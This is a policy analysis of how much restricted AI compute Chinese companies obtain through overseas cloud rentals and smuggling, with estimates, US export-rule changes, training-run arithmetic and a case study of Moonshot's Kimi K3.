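US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that a company selling computing capacity over a network is not shipping or transmitting any of these, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Selling the chips to the cloud provider was an export, but it typically needed no licence if the provider was in Malaysia.

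Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or parent was in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore have needed American permission to buy a single server of B200s, whereas Aolani could buy 36,000 of the chips without permission and lease them all to ByteDance.

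Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon rose into the top ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those imports were probably headed to smugglers. But Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could rent in nearby countries, apparently legally.

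Past rentals may not all have been legal, because the US government has changed its account of what the law was. In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers about data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies, because the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning covered only those uses. In November 2026, when it issued a new rule that restricts large rentals directly, BIS said that a rule from October 2023 had already covered some rentals. On this reading, a supplier needed a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. WilmerHale notes that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

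The reinterpretation surprised the industry, and it is hard to reconcile with how BIS and Nvidia had behaved. Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the rules were designed to let cloud companies operate outside China. If ByteDance is the main user of Aolani's Malaysian data centre, as seems likely from the size of the deal, the arrangement falls outside what BIS now allows. Nvidia seems to have moved towards a similar restriction shortly before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

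Nearly everyone involved in the rental trade, including the regulator, treated it as lawful until November 2026. A court might still rule that the largest deals were unlawful.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres inside the United States, where the chips have not been exported. Tan thinks this probably happens but finds much less information about it. He suspects that Chinese companies prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

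### The deals on record

Journalists have reported chip counts for only a handful of deals. In the table, these counts are converted into H100e at 2.5 per B200, on the assumption that INF Tech's chips are B200s or similar.

| Customer | Provider or place | Chips | H100e | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 90,000 | early 2026 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | December 2025 |
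| INF Tech | data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 5,750 | November 2025 |
| ByteDance (under consideration) | data centre in Indonesia | over 7,000 B200 | over 17,500 | early 2026 |

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that uses its chips to train AI for finance and science. Its example shows that a small company can rent this way too, without ByteDance's money or lawyers. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

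The first three rows add up to about 133,000 H100e. Even that may overstate what was running when the deals became public. ByteDance had reportedly made its first payments for the Aolani racks, but this does not show that the racks were already running.

Two important cases are missing from the table because nobody has published a firm count. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. ByteDance also rents chips from Oracle, the American software and cloud company, probably on a far larger scale than in any deal above. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of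 data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it belonged to American companies such as Oracle, which he thought were probably building for ByteDance and other clients.

The cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor could have more computing power than everything else on the list combined. According to one published forecast, their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, will reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents. At 8-bit precision a B300 is about as fast as a B200, so this would be roughly 600,000 H100e, more than four times the total of the first three rows. But this is a forecast, and the estimates below depend a good deal on how much of the planned capacity is already running.

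### Estimating the total

ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". Using a method similar to the one behind the smuggling estimates, ChinaTalk starts with clusters that Chinese companies have arranged for themselves abroad and gives each a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is public, while ByteDance's Johor cluster with Oracle is the largest source of variation. ChinaTalk adds ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and for capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports. It then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

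That makes renting the largest single source in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute, with over a third of the 2.8 million H100e total. The rental estimate is also larger than Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggling, although the two ranges overlap heavily and the smuggling estimate only runs through the end of 2025.

The deals with a published chip count make up only about 13% of the median. The rest comes from the Oracle cluster, from projects whose size ChinaTalk's author had to guess within a range, and from the multiplier. He acknowledges this and says that more research on individual sites would narrow the estimate. The estimate seems weakest for neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, but does not know how many of the companies agreed.

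King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, avoids the guesswork by looking for limits on both sides. Her lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, rests on what investigative journalists have reported Chinese companies to be renting. Her upper bound, about 9 million, is the amount of compute that anyone could rent. She reaches it by subtraction:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
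| AI chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove buyers that sell no cloud services, and sales to China | 16 million |
| Remove compute set aside for US frontier labs | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's remaining customers | 9 million |

This calculation uses no data on Chinese customers, so it would give the same 9 million if Chinese companies rented no chips at all. For the true figure to be close to that, they would have to rent almost every chip on the market, leaving nothing for the banks, drug companies and start-ups that also use the cloud. Large cloud companies also run their own products on their chips and rent out only some of them. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. The 9 million still shows that supply did not limit Chinese rentals, and that a Chinese company with money could have rented much more.

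The 670,000 figure may also be too high for a lower bound. The three deals with firm counts in the table above account for only a fifth of it, so the rest must come from other deals or from larger figures for the same ones. Reports of such deals often describe capacity that a provider has promised for the following year. If King's total includes these promises, actual use could have been lower when she published in May 2026. ChinaTalk's range starts slightly below her figure, at 600,000.

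The two estimates are closer than they look. If journalists have found 670,000 H100e and ChinaTalk's median is right, about a third of all rented compute has gone unreported. That gap is smaller than in Epoch AI's work on smuggling, where the known cases add up to less than half of the median estimate. A smaller gap seems reasonable for a lawful business in which providers advertise, borrow from banks and tell investors about large customers. But both estimates rely on the same small body of journalism, so they don't independently confirm each other.

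A better check is a separate ChinaTalk article's estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, which also comes to about 2.8 million H100e. The article warns that this involves a good deal of guessing, and that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Still, if total use is 2.8 million and the chips inside China come to about 1.8 million, as in ChinaTalk's supply-side count, about 1 million must be abroad. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's raises the stock inside China to about 2 million and leaves nearly 800,000 to be rented. A rented total of 9 million would be more than three times the demand-side estimate for all of Chinese AI.

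Chinese companies therefore seem most likely to have been renting between 600,000 and 1.2 million H100e abroad in the spring of 2026, or 3 to 6% of the world's AI compute. The higher figures are more plausible if the Johor cluster was already largely in operation.

### Why nobody has published the figure

The cloud companies could settle most of this from their own billing records. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers already measure how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, but none would say.

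Cloud providers had no obligation to publish the figure. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required them to check who their customers were, but it never put the rule into force. As far as King is aware, providers do not share the figure with the US government either. A provider that published it would risk political trouble over lawful business and reveal something about its largest customers to competitors.

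Some providers may not know how many restricted chips Chinese companies rent from them, because a Chinese company can rent through a shell company that hides its owners, or spread its work over several providers so that none of them sees the total. DayOne's accounts come closest to a disclosure, but they report revenue from data-centre space, which can't be reliably converted into a number of chips.

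### Does distance rule out large-scale training?

ChinaTalk qualifies its estimate by saying that Chinese companies probably cannot use this rented pool for large-scale training because of latency, the delay before a signal arrives. If that were right, a million H100e abroad would be good for running finished models and for small experiments, but would matter little for building new models. A reader objected under the article that the delay between China and an overseas data centre should not prevent training, and the objection seems right.

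To train a model, thousands of chips each process some of the data, combine their results, adjust the model's parameters, and repeat these steps a very large number of times. The delay that matters is the one between chips, because time spent waiting for another chip wastes money. Operators therefore put the chips in one building and join them with extremely fast links.

Engineers in China upload the program and the data, start the run, watch the progress reports and download the result. A signal takes a few hundredths of a second to go from southern China to Malaysia and back, so the command to start arrives slightly later than it would at home. The chips in Johor exchange their results as fast as they would for a local customer, because those exchanges don't pass through China.

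Moving the data takes longer but is not a serious obstacle. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), at about four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry that in about 13 hours, while the training run would last weeks or months. A finished model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each is one terabyte, which the same connection could send back in about 13 minutes.

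China's own government steers model training to hubs in remote western provinces with cheap electricity, because training tolerates delay, under a 2022 programme called "East Data, West Compute", according to *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026). The Financial Times report on Alibaba and ByteDance describes companies doing in Southeast Asia what ChinaTalk considers unlikely. Tan, who cites the report, thinks cloud compute is more than sufficient for training frontier models.

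The rented chips are spread across clusters in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere, owned by different companies. A customer who tried to train a single model across all of them would run into the delays that fast links within a cluster exist to avoid. Developers can split a run between sites, which Tan mentions as a way to hide its size, but splitting makes the engineering harder and usually the training slower. The largest cluster that one customer controls is therefore a better guide to the training runs that customer could carry out than the total of a million H100e. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be one such cluster, and the Johor site with Oracle would be a much bigger one.

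The reader who commented on ChinaTalk's article suggested a different obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data abroad. These could stop a company from using its Chinese users' records to improve a model in Malaysia. They would do less to prevent the first and largest stage of training, which mostly uses public internet text, so they don't limit how large a model the company can train there.

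Distance also matters little for running a finished model. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice a few hundredths of a second more. ByteDance plans to use the Aolani chips partly to serve customers outside China, where it earns about a quarter of its revenue. Some of the rented compute would therefore be used to make videos for foreign users and would not be available for training.

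### Leakage that someone can switch off

The American government can punish someone who smuggles a chip into Shanghai, but it cannot get the chip back, see what it is running or shut it off. The owner of a chip rented out in Johor can do all three. Tan notes that providers have the technical means to monitor what their customers run, although they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. Providers can also end a contract and lock the customer out the same day.

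Governments can pressure cloud providers, who have more to lose than smugglers because they need Nvidia's next generation of chips and its support for the current one. The Decoder reported that in 2024 Washington made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, as a condition of keeping access to Nvidia chips. The new American rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for a large Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

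Chinese companies evidently believe they could lose access. In November 2026, days before the rule appeared, a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in Nvidia capacity overseas, and others were asking data-centre operators about reservations. Reuters learned this from three unnamed people, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

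While access lasts, though, a rented chip is probably more useful than a smuggled one. It comes in a complete rack, in a building designed for it, and Nvidia will help the operator when something breaks. Smuggled chips arrive in batches and don't get that support. Counting both in H100e ignores this difference and understates how much renting matters for large training runs.

A provider's ability to switch off a customer also has limits. A provider that earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, and has borrowed billions from a bank on the basis of that revenue, will not want to find a reason to cut ByteDance off. The safeguard also depends on the provider being honest. The Information, a technology news site, reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, which had been shipped to China out of data centres in Southeast Asia. If that is accurate,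 the chips were first held in the same kind of lawful-looking facility abroad that houses rented chips. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for moving high-performance American chips onward, but smugglers can ship them without applying for one.

Cutting off a customer's access also does not undo work already finished. A company that rents a cluster for three months and trains a model on it can copy the parameters home before the contract ends, since they fit on a hard drive. It can then run the model on whatever chips it has.

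## Whether leaked compute is enough to train a frontier model

A developer that trains a model on leaked chips keeps the model even after losing the chips, so it matters how good a model those chips can produce. By the formula in the first section, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so leaked compute and training runs can be compared in FLOP.

### How large the biggest training runs are

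As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the output of 163,000 H100s over 90 days. Companies have very likely carried out larger runs since Grok 4. But the developers of the strongest closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, have not said how much compute they used, and nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate.

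The best available estimate may be a guess by a commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, who thinks about 10²⁷ FLOP is reasonable for Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. In late 2025 each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. About 300 megawatts of that would power roughly 200,000 H100s, which could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. This calculation shows only that a company could have used that much compute.

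Extending the growth trend for a year from Grok 4 gives a higher figure, 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The figure may be too high, because Grok 4 was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI estimates only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released two months before Grok 4, though it labels that estimate speculative.

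| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | Scher and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 49,000 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | a commenter's guess |
| Frontier run of July 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 810,000 | Grok 4 plus a year of trend growth |

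The chip counts are based on training with 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who can train at 8 bits needs about half as many chips, and at least one Chinese company, MiniMax, has trained a model that way.

More compute does not always make a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some people suspect it lacked improvements in method that xAI's competitors had made. A Chinese developer with better methods than xAI's could therefore match Grok 4 with less compute.

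### The leaks as single clusters

The next table assumes that all the chips in each row work together in one cluster. The last column shows how long the cluster would take to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run.

| Chips | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Days to match Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H200s | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 730 |
| ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster in Malaysia | 90,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 160 |
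| Alleged Supermicro diversion | 141,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 100 |
| ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, as forecast | 600,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 24 |
| All smuggled chips through 2025, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 22 |

By this arithmetic, more than enough restricted chips have entered China for a run of Grok 4's size. Epoch AI notes that its median estimate of smuggled compute is comparable to all the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. Even 290,000 H100e, the lower limit of its estimate, could perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

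Running the chips for longer helps only up to a point. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But 20,000 H200s would need two years to match Grok 4's run, and at the current pace frontier training compute would grow 25-fold in that time. A developer that waited a year for faster chips and better methods might finish sooner than one that started immediately.

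A developer would need to control about a quarter of the smuggled compute, by Epoch AI's median estimate, to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take half of it. It is much less certain that anyone in China controls that much compute than that the chips are there.

### Who holds the smuggled chips

Most of the buyers that reporters have found are small. One dealer's usual order is 300 chips, which could perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days if they were H100s. Another dealer's order of 2,000 could perform 6 × 10²⁴ in the same time, somewhat more than training DeepSeek-R1 took. Epoch AI also lists a $120 million order, which it counts as 2,400 chips, that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but an appliance maker is unlikely to be training a frontier model.

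A small cluster can still train a respectable model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a 688-billion-parameter language model, built for a South Korean government programme, on 512 B200s for about 70 days. At 2.5 H100e per B200 and 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. A mid-sized smuggling order would supply enough chips to train a model like this.

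A buyer with 300 H100s could not train the largest models, partly because the chips have too little memory to hold one during ordinary training. Training requires storing several numbers for each parameter, which together typically take 12 to 16 bytes. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, therefore needs 34 to 45 terabytes, which is all the memory of about 420 to 560 H100s. The data being processed needs additional memory.

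The Supermicro chips may have gone to fewer buyers. The indictment says they reached China through a network of brokers, so the number of buyers is unclear. If one large technology group received most of them, it might have had enough for a training run close in size to Grok 4's. Tom's Hardware named Alibaba as the recipient, which Alibaba denies.

One user can also rent chips from many owners. Chinese cloud companies can buy smuggled chips in several batches and rent them out, as a foreign cloud provider would. Kimi K3 may have been trained on chips rented this way.

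### Networking and repairs

Training a frontier model also requires connecting the chips. A typical Nvidia server joins eight chips with very fast links, and a slower network joins the servers to each other. A smuggled server comes with its internal links, but the buyer has to build the network between servers. If that network is poor, the chips spend time idle, waiting for data.

The 40% utilisation in the tables may be generous for such a cluster. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for Chinese developers' main stage of training on the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower links. At 25%, Epoch AI's median stock of smuggled chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days instead of 2 × 10²⁷, and the alleged Supermicro chips 2.7 × 10²⁶ instead of 4 × 10²⁶. The lower utilisation would delay a training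 run by weeks or months but not prevent it.

Larger models need larger groups of chips joined by fast links. Nvidia's newer racks join 72 chips this way. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* (2026) argues that a developer probably needs such racks for models in the class of Claude Mythos, because groups of eight chips would have to send too much data over the slower network between them. If that is right, counting chips overstates what a stock of eight-chip servers can do at today's frontier. At least one 72-chip rack has reached Shanghai, but nobody has shown that smugglers can deliver thousands of them.

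Nvidia's refusal to service smuggled chips probably matters less. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 failed on average once in ten years, about 27 would fail every day, and each failure can stop the whole run. Operators therefore save their progress often and keep spare chips ready. Without Nvidia's help, they would need more spares, bought at grey-market prices, and would diagnose faults more slowly, which would lower utilisation further.

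### Training across several sites

A developer whose chips are in several buildings can give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. The sites then exchange and combine what their copies have learned. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 5.6 terabytes, which takes about seven and a half minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

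If the sites exchanged updates after every training step, as chips in one building do, they would spend most of their time waiting, since a step usually takes seconds. If they exchanged updates every two hours, they would lose only about 6% of their time. But the sites' copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so the model would learn somewhat less from the same number of operations.

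This method could use a good part of the computing power in a stock of chips split among a few large sites. It would use little of the computing power held by hundreds of small buyers, because each site needs enough memory for its own copy of the model and the owners would have to agree to work together. A government could order them to, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has done so with smuggled chips.

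### Competition from other uses

Developers also need chips to serve their users. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 431,000 H100e to run finished models and 128,000 H100e for all its training. The training total is smaller than the cluster needed to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days, and ChinaTalk divides it among five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and other users, including state bodies.

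ChinaTalk estimates that all the training done in China in a year uses 298 million H100e-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4 alone. This is weak evidence of a limit, however, because the calculation assumes that Chinese developers train models roughly the size of DeepSeek's V3, which keeps the total low. ChinaTalk started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, raised them by half to allow for underreporting, and scaled up from there.

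Training models and answering users' questions compete for chips less than their total computing needs suggest, because they don't require the same chips. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers reserve their best chips, including H800s and smuggled Blackwells (Nvidia's generation after the H100), for training, while weaker ones can answer users' questions. Leaked chips are therefore likely to be used for training new models.

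### Experiments before the final run

The published size of a training run leaves out most of the work behind the model. Before the final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final runs with their spending on all computing for research and development. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents from the companies' stock-market listings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the published models.

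| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Total for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's is especially so because about 40% of the company's estimated training compute went into a video model whose size Denain and Wu had to guess to within a factor of ten. Excluding that model's whole family of video models from the final runs, but not from total spending, reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%.

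Spending on rented chips depends mostly on chip-hours, so the spending shares are a rough guide to how many chips a developer needs. Matching Grok 4's training run takes 163,000 H100s for 90 days. If such runs make up 22.6% of a developer's research computing, as at MiniMax, the developer needs about 177,000 H100s for a full year. At OpenAI's share of 9.6%, it needs about 420,000, nearly two thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

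A follower may be able to skip much of this. It can read what others publish, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or look for a way to do something it knows is possible. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

Scattered chips are also better suited to experiments than to final training runs. Many experiments use small models and don't depend on each other, so a developer can run one on 300 chips in one city and another on 500 chips elsewhere. Even if chips smuggled in small orders never end up in a large cluster, they can run experiments that would otherwise take up the developer's best cluster.

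### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best test so far of what a Chinese developer can do with limited access to chips. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released it in July 2026 and published its parameters later that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. But each token passes through only 104 billion of them, which reduces the computation needed to train and run the model.

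Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources said the chips were H200s. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal and declined to say which chips were involved.

How much leaked compute the cluster contains depends partly on the type of chip. If the chips are H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, the cluster has the same peak speed as the same number of H200s and may contain no leaked chips at all. If they are H20s, which have only about 15% of the H100's peak speed, the cluster amounts to 3,000 H100e. If they are H200s, they still may not have leaked, since the US government began considering licences for them in January 2026. The Next Web also says the location of the chips is unclear, so Alibaba may be passing on capacity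 that it rents abroad.

Other reports concern Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (the GB300 contains Blackwell Ultra chips). Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwells. A person familiar with the company confirmed to reporters that Moonshot could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. Buying them would have broken US rules, but many people considered renting legal at the time.

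Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* cites The Information's report that Moonshot used Blackwells at two Chinese companies. Neither company reportedly had enough for the job, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across data centres. If the account is right, scattered ownership and small servers made training harder but didn't prevent it.

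Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the training took place on each group of chips, but the Alibaba cluster appears large enough to have done all of it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or about 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for K3. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 20,000 H200s could process about 100 trillion tokens. Moonshot does not seem to have published the size of its training data, but 100 trillion tokens would be an extraordinary amount. With 30 trillion tokens, the main stage of training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4% of Grok 4's total.

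This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Moonshot invested heavily in it. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company trained nine specialised models and combined their skills in K3. It also created 51.2 million isolated software environments for training and testing. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than the main stage of training, so it may explain why a company with 20,000 chips sought Blackwells.

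After the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it also had too few chips to serve its users, although it reportedly runs K3 on H20s. It is already planning a much larger model, K4, and wants more Blackwells for it. If Moonshot could easily get leaked chips in any quantity, it would not have these problems, unless it lacked the money to buy them.

### How good K3 is

K3 came close to the best American models of July 2026 in independent tests of general ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave it 57.1 on its Intelligence Index, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. K3 also ranked first on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites without knowing which models built them.

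Kimi K3 did much worse at cyberattacks, according to the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws on which the model gained the power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
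| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 | step 11 |

The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures ability rather than willingness to help. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven.

Mowshowitz thinks the general benchmarks overstate K3's abilities, partly because Moonshot ran its tests at the highest effort setting, where the model takes more time and writes more. He places K3 about six months behind the American frontier overall, with a wider gap in the main stage of training and a narrower one in later training. He also cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that K3's main training stage produced a model about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. If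 so, Moonshot reached roughly last year's level in the part of training that takes the most data, probably with much less compute than Epoch AI estimates for Opus 4.

### Copying from a stronger model

K3 may owe some of its strength to distillation from American models, as well as to chips. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already done the experiments and training that made those answers good.

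Training on another model's answers takes little compute. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, which is a high estimate, a model of K3's size could train on all of them with about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which 26 H100s could supply in 90 days. Collecting good answers without being cut off is harder than training on them, but chip controls don't prevent that collection.

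Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to train K3, but The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the uneven test results support him. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with advanced cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain little about them. A model trained on those answers would therefore be good at ordinary programming but poor at cyberattacks.

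The pattern is consistent with training on Claude's answers, but a model that had never seen them could show it too. GLM-5.2 also failed to gain full control on any of the 41 flaws, so this weakness may be common to open-weight models or to models trained with less compute. Writing a complete exploit is a long task in which one mistake can ruin the result, and large models may be better at such tasks.

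There is also evidence that copying cannot be the whole explanation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind WebDev Arena, told The Information that K3 is a reason to doubt that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to beat it on his leaderboard. Moonshot has also published new designs and their code, and claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as its predecessor, K2. Mowshowitz has no doubt that Moonshot distilled Claude, but he considers distillation "nothing close to the whole story".

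That seems the most reasonable reading, so K3 does not show that 20,000 H200s and some Blackwells are enough to build a model nearly as good as Fable from scratch. They may have been enough only because Moonshot could learn from Fable. The amount of leaked compute a follower needs therefore depends partly on how well American companies protect their models from copying. A capable model is equally dangerous, though, whether its developer built it from scratch or copied from another model.

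### Last year's frontier, today's and the lead

Leaked compute is enough to match the frontier of 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took about 49,000 H100s for 90 days, and the cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance would be nearly twice that size. Renting is easier than smuggling because rented chips are already in one place with a working network. Smuggled chips could also be enough if a large company collected a substantial share of them. Methods have improved since 2025, so matching that year's frontier now takes fewer chips. Judging by K3, a start-up can get much of the way there with about 20,000 chips and some help from other people's models.

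Matching today's frontier is much harder. If the guess of 10²⁷ FLOP is about right, training a frontier model in 90 days would take 325,000 H100s, so one developer would need half of the smuggled compute in Epoch AI's median estimate. There is no public evidence that anyone has gathered nearly that many smuggled chips. The cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle could train such a model in about 50 days if it reaches its forecast size, but the American government can now refuse a licence for such an arrangement under the November 2026 rule. A follower can come close on many tests with much less compute, as K3 did, but the cyber results suggest that it won't come as close on the abilities that worry governments most.

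Leaked compute does not look like enough to lead the world in AI. A leader has no better model to copy and has to use its own compute on experiments that fail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, four times as much as a year earlier. All the smuggled chips and chips rented abroad add up to about the same amount, but they are split among many competing companies. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP will be followed a year later by one of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would need about 1.6 million H100s for 90 days, or nearly all the leaked compute.

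A large advance in methods might let a Chinese developer lead with far fewer chips. But American companies can use published methods too, and they have more chips, so the advance would have to stay secret for some time to make up for the difference in compute. Moonshot's improvements to K3 are already public.

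## Whether leaked compute keeps rivals too close for anyone to slow down

A rival can push the leading AI developer to hurry if it is close enough to overtake the leader if the leader stopped. Leaks too small to produce the world's best model could therefore still matter if they keep Chinese developers a few months behind American ones instead of a year or two. Whether they do matter depends on how much of China's compute comes from leaks, how much time that compute saves, and whether the leaders would use a longer lead to slow down.

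### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk has published the fullest breakdown of the compute that Chinese companies own or rent. It dates from the spring of 2026 and leaves out the H200s that the US government had just begun to license.

| Source | H100e, median | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
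| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
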